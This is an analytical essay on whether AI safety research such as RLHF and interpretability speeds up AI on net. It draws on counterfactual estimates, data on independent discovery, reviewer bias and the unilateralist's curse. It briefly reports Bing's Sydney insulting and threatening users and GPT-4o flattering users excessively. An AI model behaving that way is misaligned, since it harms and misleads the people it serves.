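If investment rises by 2% to 5% for a year and progress speeds up by the same percentage (*a* = 1), AI arrives roughly 1 to 2.6 weeks sooner. If returns to investment diminish, *a* is smaller and AI arrives sooner by less. Christiano guessed that the increase would bring AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. If the increase is 5%, his one-year guess implies that *a* is below about 0.4.

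Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Three inputs account for the difference. Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI, and so speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. That multiplier alone raises Christiano's figure of one or two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also expected one year's extra investment to raise later investment, and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously.

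The difference between the two results matters for judging the research, although Habryka considered them fairly close. At the exchange rate of 10 from Christiano's *A* × *B* × *C* model, one week of acceleration cancels out ten weeks of safety progress, while 16 weeks cancels out about three years. RLHF research could plausibly have produced ten weeks of safety progress, but three years is much less plausible.

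These figures concern the release of ChatGPT, not one person's research. In a note he later added to his post, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Over four years, 0.3% is a little more than four days, which is consistent with his statement that he had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He ranked himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

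### What later events could settle

Within weeks, on 1 February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any previous consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. This growth was evidence that ChatGPT was not a minor product, but nobody could tell from it how much of the success came from RLHF, or when a similar product would otherwise have appeared.

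Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, came closer to a test. It insulted and threatened users that February, and the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next-best method produced something a company couldn't sell. A commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Gwern added that Sydney could search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it. The comparison therefore didn't isolate the effect of RLHF, and Gwern was guessing that Sydney lacked it.

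A laboratory could test this more cleanly by training two copies of one model, one with RLHF and one on example conversations, and letting the public try to abuse both. That would show whether Christiano was right about imitation learning, but it could not show whether Google would have rushed out a competitor if the first popular chatbot had appeared six months later.

There was also no written forecast to check. Habryka recalled telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that Christiano doubted the effect would be so large. But Christiano remembered his position as being that RLHF was always going to happen, and that doing it early let safety researchers move on to harder problems. Habryka admitted he might have misremembered. If each had written down a probability in 2020 that RLHF would be essential to a major commercial product within three years,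 at least one of them could have learned something definite from ChatGPT.

Habryka also noticed an inconsistency in the case for RLHF. He said its supporters used to argue that the work might well not happen without them, which made its benefits look large. If so, they couldn't also dismiss the harm as something that would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that the benefit and the harm came at different times, because early RLHF helped safety research before it mattered much commercially. His position is coherent, but it makes the benefit depend on what safety researchers could do with the extra time.

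Christiano overestimated how quickly RLHF would lead to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but says he was off by a factor of about 100. Applying RLHF to language models and building the first prototype of a more advanced method also took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that worked with smaller models. These errors reduce the work's estimated benefit but don't change its estimated harm.

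It is also unclear which effects should be attributed to RLHF. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that it did harm is that people concerned about safety helped train large language models at all. Amodei has confirmed that OpenAI's safety team helped scale them up, because its members thought that forecasting AI trends would make others take the trends and safety seriously. Another former colleague reportedly said that the team also wanted models good enough for RLHF. If larger language models count as a side effect of safety research, the $10 billion estimate could be far too low. But one defender of the team's decision to help argues that if companies had scaled up their models later, they would have had better chips and been in a greater hurry, leaving less time to study each generation.

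### H3, AutoGPT and Anthropic's effect on the race

Smaller cases might be easier to judge because fewer events lie between the research and its effect. One example is H3, a model design from December 2022 whose makers credited Anthropic's research on induction heads. In a standard transformer, attention compares every part of a text with every other part, so the computation grows with *n*², where *n* is the text's length. H3 replaces most of the attention with a method whose computation grows with *n* log *n*. If a text becomes 32 times longer, from 1,024 units to 32,768, attention needs 1,024 times as much computation, while H3's method needs 48 times as much.

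Lawrence Chan, who wrote the publishing guidance with Hobbhahn partly because of H3, doubts that H3's gains lasted, since most clever changes to neural network design stop helping as models grow. The exceptions he gives include better ways of representing each word's position in a text. He still didn't recommend publishing everything, because a single lasting improvement could have a very large effect.

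Another participant answered that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment. That is a fair reply, because a project that does almost no harm can still be net harmful if it does even less good. By this person's count, more and better papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment.

The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts is more confident about the gains. His August 2025 essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists H3 and BASED, a related design, among the improvements that came from induction heads. It also mentions a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a record-breaking image classifier, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved models that process images. Potts wants to persuade sceptics that the field is useful, so his list may be generous. But he thinks interpretability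 has not come close to achieving its goal in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected its training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, interpretability tools played no part.

If Potts is right on both points, the field's ratio of safety to capabilities was worse in 2025 than its supporters had hoped. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used on Claude Opus 4.6 is a more recent example of a safety benefit. The H3 acknowledgement shows where an idea came from, but not whether H3's designers would have found it elsewhere.

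AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal through a long series of steps, raises the same problem. Before GPT-4's release, the safety organisation ARC Evals tested whether the model could act on its own, and OpenAI described the tests in a public document. One forum commenter suggested that this document had inspired AutoGPT's creators, but thought the tests had brought such programs forward by no more than a few weeks, because many others, including the developers of the software toolkit LangChain, were already building similar things. AutoGPT's creators could confirm whether they had read the document. The estimate of a few weeks is harder to check, though the existence of LangChain is better evidence of replaceability than Christiano had for RLHF.

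A third estimate concerns a whole company. In 2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that its existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by three to five months, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. Another participant in the discussion objected that releasing a product three months early doesn't make more advanced AI arrive three months early.

How much ChatGPT's release date mattered depends on what makes people invest. If a famous product starts a rush and the money then takes a fixed time to arrive, releasing the product earlier brings everything after it forward. If investors respond to how capable the best systems are, the date mattered little, because GPT-4 would soon have impressed them anyway. The second participant expected the truth to be somewhere in between, and noted that ChatGPT also made policymakers pay attention sooner. The same distinction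 applies to Habryka's estimate, and economists could study it with data from other technologies.

### How soon others would have got there

There is more data on replaceability than on any other part of these disputes. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams invented almost all of them independently at nearly the same time. If that were true of research in general, a single project would rarely make much difference to what people eventually discover.

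But someone who collects famous inventions does not learn how often ordinary research has a double. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that started from a broader population:

| Population | What counted as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,947 scientists surveyed in 1966 | A rival had already published the result of a current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
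| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | Another team was independently solving a closely related protein | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | Several papers introduced the term in the same year | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| US patents, 1998 to 2014 | The patent office had to decide who invented something first | 0.02% |

Clancy uses these rates to ask what would have happened if the first team had given up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so within *t* years is:

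(1 − *p*)^*t*

If *p* is 2% to 3%, there is a 54% to 67% chance that the idea would still be undiscovered after 20 years. A typical paper is therefore much less replaceable than its authors might think. The calculation assumes that *p* stays constant, but an idea may become easier to find as knowledge around it grows, or less likely to be found if the field moves on.

It also treats all ideas alike, although important ones attract more people. In structural biology, Clancy reports, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If *p* is 10% for an important idea, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. Lemley's surveys and the low average rates can therefore both be right. Ideas are most likely to be missed when nobody recognises their importance in advance.

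RLHF may have been such an idea in 2017. Christiano recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. By 2022, the commercial value of RLHF was much easier to see. This history gives some support to Habryka's view of the early research and to Christiano's view of what would have happened later.

For Tracer, the July 2028 date assumed for the rival is optimistic by the standards of these studies. If groups like the rival turn up at random, six months apart on average, there is about an 86% chance that at least one appears in any given year. AI research may well move that fast when many companies want the same thing, as they might with cheaper training, but it is less likely to for an auditing tool that few people are trying to build. The researchers should therefore estimate separately how soon others would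 find each use, instead of applying one date to the whole tool.

The protein figures are the most reliable because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists submit a protein's structure before they publish. The bank keeps each submission secret until publication, usually for two to six months, so a second team that submits the same protein during that time has almost certainly worked independently. The study found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of 67,297 projects.

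In one race, a team in California submitted a structure on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden submitted nearly the same one a week later. The California structure became public in June and the Leiden one in August. This suggests that without the California team, the world would have waited about two more months. Few other fields keep records that allow such an estimate. AI companies could create them by depositing dated, sealed descriptions of sensitive results with a trusted third party. Such records would have shown how far apart in time the two cryptographic discoveries of 2026 were, without revealing the methods.

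Hill and Stein also tested how well scientists judge their competition. They asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, the 822 who responded put the chance of losing a race before publication at 27%. The actual rate was about 3%, or 8% for the most comparable projects. Respondents also expected to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner if they lost, but the actual difference was about 21%.

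| If a rival publishes first | Scientists' estimate | All races | Most comparable races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of still publishing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9% of the people contacted responded, and some may have been thinking of a broader kind of overlap than the study measured. Even so, the answers suggest that researchers who feel rivals are close behind may be overestimating the competition by a factor of three or more, and so underestimating their own responsibility for what follows. The study tests this only for the last few months of a project, when both teams have nearly finished.

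The records also show that losing teams keep working. Teams that learned of a rival's result before submitting their own took 1.4 years longer to submit than teams that had already submitted when they learned of it. They also tended to study more structures, and to write more about what a protein does than about its shape. If Tracer comes out first, the rival group may likewise build something different, such as a better auditing tool or a more efficient training method. An estimate that accounts only for the rival's original release date leaves out this new work.

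Competition can change the quality of research as well as its timing. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and that scientists then rush to publish before their work is ready. So joining a race that others would have won anyway may still do harm if it makes everyone less careful. Shlegeris's question about what a company would have done by itself doesn't cover this effect.

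### Whether funders and reviewers predict results

Funders' records test a different part of the estimate, which is whether a project will do what its supporters expect. In 2021, Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research, had made in 2018 and 2019. Using public information, Sempere judged that 11 had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse, but found too little information to judge the other six. These were one person's judgements, and Sempere did not compare the grantees with rejected applicants, who might have done the same work with other funding.

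The funder Open Philanthropy asks its staff to attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as whether a group will reach a milestone. In 2022, it published the results of several hundred predictions. Overall, events happened about as often as staff had predicted, although staff were too confident when they were almost certain. This is good evidence that grantmakers can forecast what a grantee will do. But the results are little help in judging what would have happened without the grant, because a milestone counts as reached even if another funder would have paid for the work.

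Expert reviewers of NIH grants could tell good proposals from weaker ones, but were poor at ranking the good ones. A 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the best-scoring projects and found that the scores barely separated the more productive from the less productive.

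Machine learning reviewers often disagree with one another. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS gave 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. A later analysis found no correlation between the quality scores reviewers gave accepted papers and how often those papers were later cited.

All of these studies measure success, but a project's success can cause harm. If engineers cite Tracer hundreds of times because it makes training cheaper, a reviewer who predicted many citations would score well, even though the project might have made the world less safe. A funder could instead ask reviewers to predict how many companies will use Tracer in training by the end of 2028, and how many will use it in audits. Both numbers would be at least partly observable, and comparing them with the predictions would show whether reviewers can foresee the uses that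 matter.

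## The biases each approach invites

A reviewer who makes random mistakes will approve some bad projects and stop some good ones, and over many decisions the mistakes partly cancel out. A bias pushes every decision the same way, so its effects add up. Explicit estimates and screening rules invite different biases, some of which arise even when everyone is honest and careful.

### Inputs chosen by people who want the project

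The people who know most about a project are usually the ones who hope to carry it out, which can bias their judgment of its risks. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised this worry in *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a post written during the debate over the risks of the language model GPT-2. Most of his colleagues seemed to agree that they needn't worry much about advancing capabilities, because someone else would probably do the same work within six months. Krueger mostly agreed, since he had dropped ambitious capabilities projects himself and had always seen somebody else do them soon afterwards. But nobody had examined the question thoroughly, and he feared that the consensus might come from groupthink and motivated reasoning, in which people accept a conclusion because it lets them continue their research. He thought it could be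 worth having up to four people study the question for up to two years.

An explicit estimate has several inputs, and wishful thinking can bias each of them. With the larger of Tracer's two invented capability shares, the weighted harm is twice the benefit. Suppose the researchers double the tool's share of safety progress, halve its share of capability progress and halve the exchange rate. Each change is well within the range of honest disagreement, but together they divide the ratio of harm to benefit by eight, so the harm becomes a quarter of the benefit.

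Public works provide the best record of how wrong such estimates can be. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with results for 2,062 projects in 104 countries. Rail lines cost 40% more than forecast on average and attracted 34% fewer passengers, so planners overstated the benefit per dollar by a factor of roughly 1.40/0.66, or 2.1. Across eight types of project, from roads to dams, the typical overestimate was between 50% and 200%. Forecasts did not improve over the 86 years of records. Only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits, but their results were similar. Flyvbjerg and Bester blame optimism and, in some cases, deliberate misrepresentation.

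The evidence that researchers' opinions affect their calculations is weaker. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 teams that used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes, and reported that teams who favoured immigration found more positive effects. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, a reanalysis, traces the result to a coding error that excluded four teams whose findings contradicted it. With those teams included, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

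Asking an AI system for the inputs, as Wehner partly did in his forecast, may not remove the problem. Dash, Reymond and colleagues found in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* that language models assigned a persona can reason towards conclusions that suit that identity.

Flyvbjerg and Bester propose reference class forecasting as the main remedy. Planners look up how wrong the forecasts for similar projects were, then adjust the new forecast by that amount. A rail planner would multiply the expected cost by about 1.4 and the expected number of passengers by 0.66. Britain and Denmark require the method for some public investments. No one has a comparable record of how much safety projects sped up AI, though funders could start one for effects they can observe, such as how many companies adopt a tool.

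Flyvbjerg and Bester also want independent audits, and penalties for forecasters who are badly wrong. Forecasters have already faced lawsuits over a Sydney toll tunnel that went bankrupt after drawing less than half the predicted traffic. A forecast of counterfactual harm is harder to penalise because nobody learns the right answer. It is also unclear whether to adjust such a forecast up or down. If Shah is right that safety researchers feel more pressure to avoid capabilities work than to do it, some of them will exaggerate the harm. An assessor with no stake in the project would help with errors in either direction.

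### The best-looking of twenty projects

Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that some of the overestimates in public works could arise without any optimism. Governments build the projects that look best on paper, and a project is more likely to look best if its forecasters happened to err in its favour. This is the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006). People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

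Suppose a funder compares 20 projects that are all truly worth zero. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each project has an even chance of looking better than zero, so the chance that none of them does is 0.5²⁰, or less than one in a million. The chance that all 20 estimates fall below a level *x* is:

Φ(*x*)²⁰

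Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single estimate falls below *x*. The result reaches one half when *x* is about 1.8, and the highest estimate averages slightly more, about 1.9. The funder therefore expects 1.9 units from the winning project and gets nothing. The best of three projects, the case Smith and Winkler used as an illustration, looks worth 0.85, and the best of 100 looks worth 2.5.

The curse weakens slowly as the projects' true values move further apart. If three projects have true values one unit apart, the funder will pick the best one 73% of the time and still overestimate the value of its choice by an average of 0.54 units. Smith and Winkler originally gave this average as 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

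The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the estimate is too optimistic, but the choice may still be a good one. A funder who must fund one of 20 projects, and is equally unsure about all of them, should still pick the one with the highest estimate. But to decide whether a project is net harmful, the funder has to compare it with zero. If all 20 projects had a true value of −0.5, the highest estimate would still be about 1.4, and the chance that at least one project looked beneficial would be over 99.9%.

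The danger is greater when some estimates are much less certain than others, because the estimates with the largest errors tend to be the most extreme. Among equally good projects, the one the funder understands least is the most likely to rank first. In AI safety, this favours speculative research over another careful study of a well-studied problem, whether or not the speculative research is better.

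The standard correction is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation, a method that Mudd (2026) tested at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections for companies that test versions of a product and adopt the winner. Uncorrected estimates worked best for choosing a version, but when the versions were similar, cross-fitting best predicted how well the winner would do. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to pick a winner and another to value it. A research funder could copy this by having one panel choose a project and a second panel, which has not seen the first panel's scores, estimate its value.

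### Missing effects and false precision

An estimate covers only the effects that someone has put a number on. The inequality for Tracer has terms for safety and capability progress, but none for censorship or misplaced trust. Leaving those two effects out treats them as zero, which nobody who has thought about them believes.

US agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 11 of 30 major rules that the White House reviewed in fiscal year 2023, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Some people ignore an effect because it has no number, while others use it to justify whatever they already wanted. The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom the center quotes, think unquantified effects may be causing both too little regulation and too much. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Certainty*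 (2016), they observe that regulators omit benefits often and costs only occasionally. In AI safety, several harms are among the hardest effects to quantify, so an estimate with gaps may well make a project look better than it is.

*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examines one response, breakeven analysis, which involves calculating how large the missing effect would have to be to reverse the result. With the smaller capability share, Tracer produces a net gain of about seven hours of safety progress, so censorship and misplaced trust would have to set the safety field back by more than that to make the tool net harmful. If the field employed 1,000 people, seven hours would be about ten months of one person's work. A reviewer who can't measure misplaced trust may still be able to judge whether it would do that much damage. Gryphon's team used the same method to calculate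 how often someone would have to misuse a virus for misuse to be as dangerous as accidents. The method is limited because somebody then has to judge whether misuse is that frequent.

Even when an estimate includes every effect, a single figure can make it look far more reliable than it is. The ratio of harm to benefit for Tracer depends on the safety share, the capability share and the exchange rate. Suppose that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, and the uncertainty in the ratio is a factor of:

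3^√3 ≈ 7

A ratio of 0.2 could then easily be anything from 0.03 to 1.3. Tracer would be an excellent project at 0.03 and net harmful at 1.3. Reporting only "0.2" would hide that uncertainty, which is the most important result of the calculation.

One remedy is to report the range, along with the input that would change the decision. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that this can fail too, because agencies may find that the range is very wide, or may know what could happen without being able to assign probabilities. An estimate can't settle the decision in either case, and stating it more precisely makes that harder to notice.

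### Credit and blame counted twice

Adding up counterfactual estimates can also count the same effect twice. Suppose engineers combine Tracer with another laboratory's dataset, neither is useful to them alone, and AI arrives a week sooner as a result. If either had been missing, AI would not have arrived sooner, so each laboratory's estimate is a full week. The estimates add up to two weeks, although AI arrived only one week sooner.

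The opposite happens if either of two tools would have been enough. Each team can truthfully claim that its release made no difference, so their estimates add up to zero. Conjecture had this kind of case in mind when it warned that small accelerations add up if every researcher excuses them as replaceable. In the RLHF dispute, Christiano worried about overcounting, objecting that credit on the scale of $10 billion for each cause would add up to too much.

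One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a shared effect among the people who produced it. Each team's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, across every order in which the teams could have arrived. In both examples, each team is responsible for half a week. The shares add up to the correct total, which a funder needs when reviewing a whole portfolio.

A team that is deciding for itself and can take the other team's plans as fixed should still use the ordinary counterfactual, because it shows the difference the team's choice will make. But if both teams are reasoning the same way at the same time, neither plan is fixed. They would do better to compare what happens if both release their tools with what happens if neither does.

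### Sorting by label

Reviewers can apply a screening rule quickly only if it depends on something they can see quickly. A project's label is the easiest thing to see, but it can be a poor guide to the project's effects. A rule that favoured "interpretability" would treat a tool for auditors and Goodfire's training method alike. In biology, Godbold and colleagues found that "gain of function" covers thousands of harmless papers and misses many of the worrying ones. Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, blame the term itself for some of the confusion. In policy debates it first referred to two H5N1 studies, then spread to coronavirus experiments without a definition that most scientists accepted.

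In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on labels by adding a second stage. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints for listed agents, techniques and policy terms, and 2,361 matched. They then had the language model GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the research altered which hosts a pathogen infects. The model gave 232 of these papers an average of at least 3 on one or more criteria. The word search alone would have sent reviewers all 1,000, more than four times as many.

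The 232 papers the method picked out are not necessarily dangerous. Experts have not checked the results on a large scale, and one of the papers was a study of how bat coronaviruses reach people, which has an obvious public health purpose. The scores also depended on the model used. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16, while a second model gave the same kind of papers an average of 0.19. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 did not agree closely enough on any criterion to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions.

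The search may also have missed dangerous papers. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 of the papers it excluded, and the average was close to zero. But even if none of the 500 was dangerous, the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for events nobody has seen puts the upper limit on the dangerous share at 3/500, or 0.6%. That would allow for about 300 dangerous papers among the roughly 50,000 excluded.

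The best-known remedy is to define the research by its effects. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes the NSABB's 2016 proposal as the first in American policy to do this. The proposal covered research based on the pathogen it was likely to create, regardless of the starting organism. A comparable rule for AI would judge a project by how much cheaper it would make training, whatever its field. But reviewers then have to predict an effect, which is slower and brings back some of the uncertainty of an explicit estimate.

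### Relabelling work to pass

Labels become even less informative once funding depends on them. The Tracer team could truthfully describe its tool to a safety funder as an aid to auditors and to an AI company as a way to clean training data. Safetywashing, which Ren and colleagues warned about, works in much the same way.

Researchers can also seek a more lenient reviewer instead of relabeling their work. Sharma and colleagues point out that biologists who want to avoid a strict journal can post their papers on a preprint server, where checks for dual use are looser or absent.

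It is hard to say how often people do either on purpose. Many of the worrying papers that Godbold and colleagues found don't use the phrase "gain of function", but researchers in that field generally don't use it, so its absence isn't evidence that anyone was hiding something.

Reviewers can make relabelling harder by judging the methods section and ignoring the summary. They can also audit a random sample of the projects that passed, as the 2026 US policy allows.

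### Safety forgone

If a reviewer approves a project that causes harm, people can find out who approved it, but if the reviewer rejects a project that would have prevented harm, probably nobody will ever know. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act. A parent shows this bias by refusing a vaccine that kills one child in a million when the disease it prevents kills ten in a million.

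Most screening rules list features that count against a project but don't consider what the world loses without it. A participant in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* found it "extremely weird" to reject an action for any negative effect, however many positive effects it has. Similarly, under the 2026 US policy, a scientist who fails to report dangerous research can lose federal funding for years, while one who abandons a useful experiment out of caution faces no penalty.

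But reviewers don't always lean towards refusal. Stanford's panel asked for many changes and eventually approved all 41 projects. Some extra caution is also reasonable when wrongly going ahead is harder to undo than wrongly refusing. If a funder rejects Tracer by mistake, it can reverse that decision next year, but nobody can withdraw the code once the team has published it.

Reviewers could check whether their caution is justified by writing down what would be lost with every refusal, in the same unit as the harm. Refusing Tracer would lose almost nine hours of safety progress under the first set of invented numbers. Funders could also track what happens to rejected projects, some of which other people will carry out.

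### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate, unbiased screen will produce mostly false positives if harmful projects are rare. Suppose that 15 of 20,000 papers are harmful, close to the proportion that Godbold and colleagues found among papers using the phrase "gain of function". Suppose also that a screen catches 90% of the harmful papers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
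|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Harmless | 999 | 18,986 | 19,985 |
| Total | 1,013 | 18,987 | 20,000 |

Only 13.5 of the 1,013 flagged papers, or about 1.3%, are harmful. A reviewer who hears that the screen is "90% accurate" might assume that a flagged paper is probably harmful.

Even if the screen caught all 15 harmful papers, the share of flagged papers that are harmful would rise only to 1.5%. For half the flagged papers to be harmful, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless paper in 1,500, instead of one in 20.

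A second check is easier to achieve. If reviewers apply another test with the same accuracy to the 1,013 flagged papers, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 62 papers remain flagged, of which 12 are harmful. The harmful share of flagged papers rises from 1.3% to almost 20%, but the number of harmful papers that get through also rises, from 1.5 to almost three. The two tests' errors probably won't be fully independent, since a paper that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the next.

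How much the false positives matter depends on what happens to a flagged project. If someone spends ten hours reading each of the 1,013 flagged papers, finding each harmful one takes about 750 hours, which might be worthwhile if it could help prevent a pandemic. If every flag stops a grant, the screen halts 74 harmless projects for each harmful one. A flag from a screen for rare harms should therefore usually lead to further review rather than determine the outcome.

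The result also depends heavily on how common harmful projects are, which nobody knows for AI safety research. If one project in ten were net harmful, two-thirds of the projects flagged by the same screen would be harmful. People who disagree about whether a screen is too strict may be disagreeing about how common harmful projects are.

### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has assumed that one reviewer or funder makes each decision, but often several groups could carry out the same project, and only one has to go ahead for it to happen. Suppose ten groups could each release a harmful tool. All of them want to reduce risk, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the tool safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases the tool is about 65%.

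Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named and analysed this problem. If *N* groups each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one proceeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, so no group is biased. But the most optimistic group decides what happens. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group has a 16% chance of going ahead, and five groups have a 58% chance that at least one will. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done so earlier but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

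The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent. AI safety groups read the same papers, hire from one another and share assumptions, so they will often be wrong together. If they always made the same judgement, the chance of release would be 10%, however many groups there were. If they agreed completely half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make consulting the other groups less useful, because ten groups that make the same mistake can't correct each other.

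Pooling judgements works very well when errors are mostly independent. If the ten groups in the example vote, and the tool is released only if at least six vote for it, the chance of a wrong release falls from 65% to about one in 7,000. A shared rule can have a similar effect without a vote if every group follows it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers together. The pause held until the following February, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines.

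Groups that can't talk to each other, perhaps because the information itself is dangerous, can still require a higher estimate before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues advise each group to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, a group acting alone should proceed if its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The Tracer team knows of one likely rival, so it should require somewhat better evidence than if no other team could build such a tool.

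The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people have often benefited when individuals defied the majority, as Ignaz Semmelweis did when he urged doctors to wash their hands. People already face strong pressure to conform, and a general principle of deference would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, though they suspect that people remember the successes of defiance better than its failures. One commenter suggested a compromise, "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would also keep the groups' errors independent.

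Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often has the problem under control. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. In his view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he counts future AI as all three. The same distinction applies to Tracer, because a funder or a test group may still stop the project if the team wrongly starts it, but there is no later check after publication.

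### When one group can veto

The curse works in reverse when any one group can block a project. If ten reviewers must all agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful project harmful, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example of this reversed problem. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a model of decisions in companies, finds that requiring unanimity amplifies members' negative valuations and dampens their positive ones. Letting any member proceed alone has the opposite effect.

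When a project needs several approvals, each reviewer can have a veto. Under the 2026 US policy, a pathogen project may have to satisfy its investigator, the university's review entity, the government-wide board and the funding agency. If each could veto the project and independently had a 10% chance of wrongly stopping useful research, together they would stop about 34% of useful projects. Omission bias would make this worse, since each reviewer has more to fear from approving a project than from refusing it.

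Armstrong advises people who hold a veto to raise their estimate of the project's benefit, whereas people who can act alone should lower theirs. An institution can also replace the vetoes with a majority vote, or let applicants appeal to someone who sees all the reviewers' reasons.

The Tracer team could face both problems. If its university, its funder and an ethics panel must all approve the project, one mistaken refusal could end it. Once the tool exists, any of the four researchers could post the code online, so the code could get out if just one of them misjudged the danger.

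## When a rule decides better than an estimate

Even an unbiased estimate may be too rough to use. How much weight a funder should give it depends on how large its error is compared with the real differences between projects. A short calculation shows when the funder would do just as well to follow a fixed rule instead.

Suppose that projects of a certain kind have true net values that average *m*, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *s*. A team estimates the value of a new project as *x*. The estimate is right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of *e*. If the true values and the errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best guess is a weighted average:

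best guess = *w* × *x* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

The prior mean, *m*, is what the funder expects before seeing the estimate. If *m* is +1 and the spread is 2, about 31% of projects are net harmful. With an error of 10, the estimate gets a weight of 4/104, or about 4%, so an estimate of −10 lowers the best guess only from +1 to +0.6. The best guess turns negative only when the estimate falls below −25, which happens with about one project in 185.

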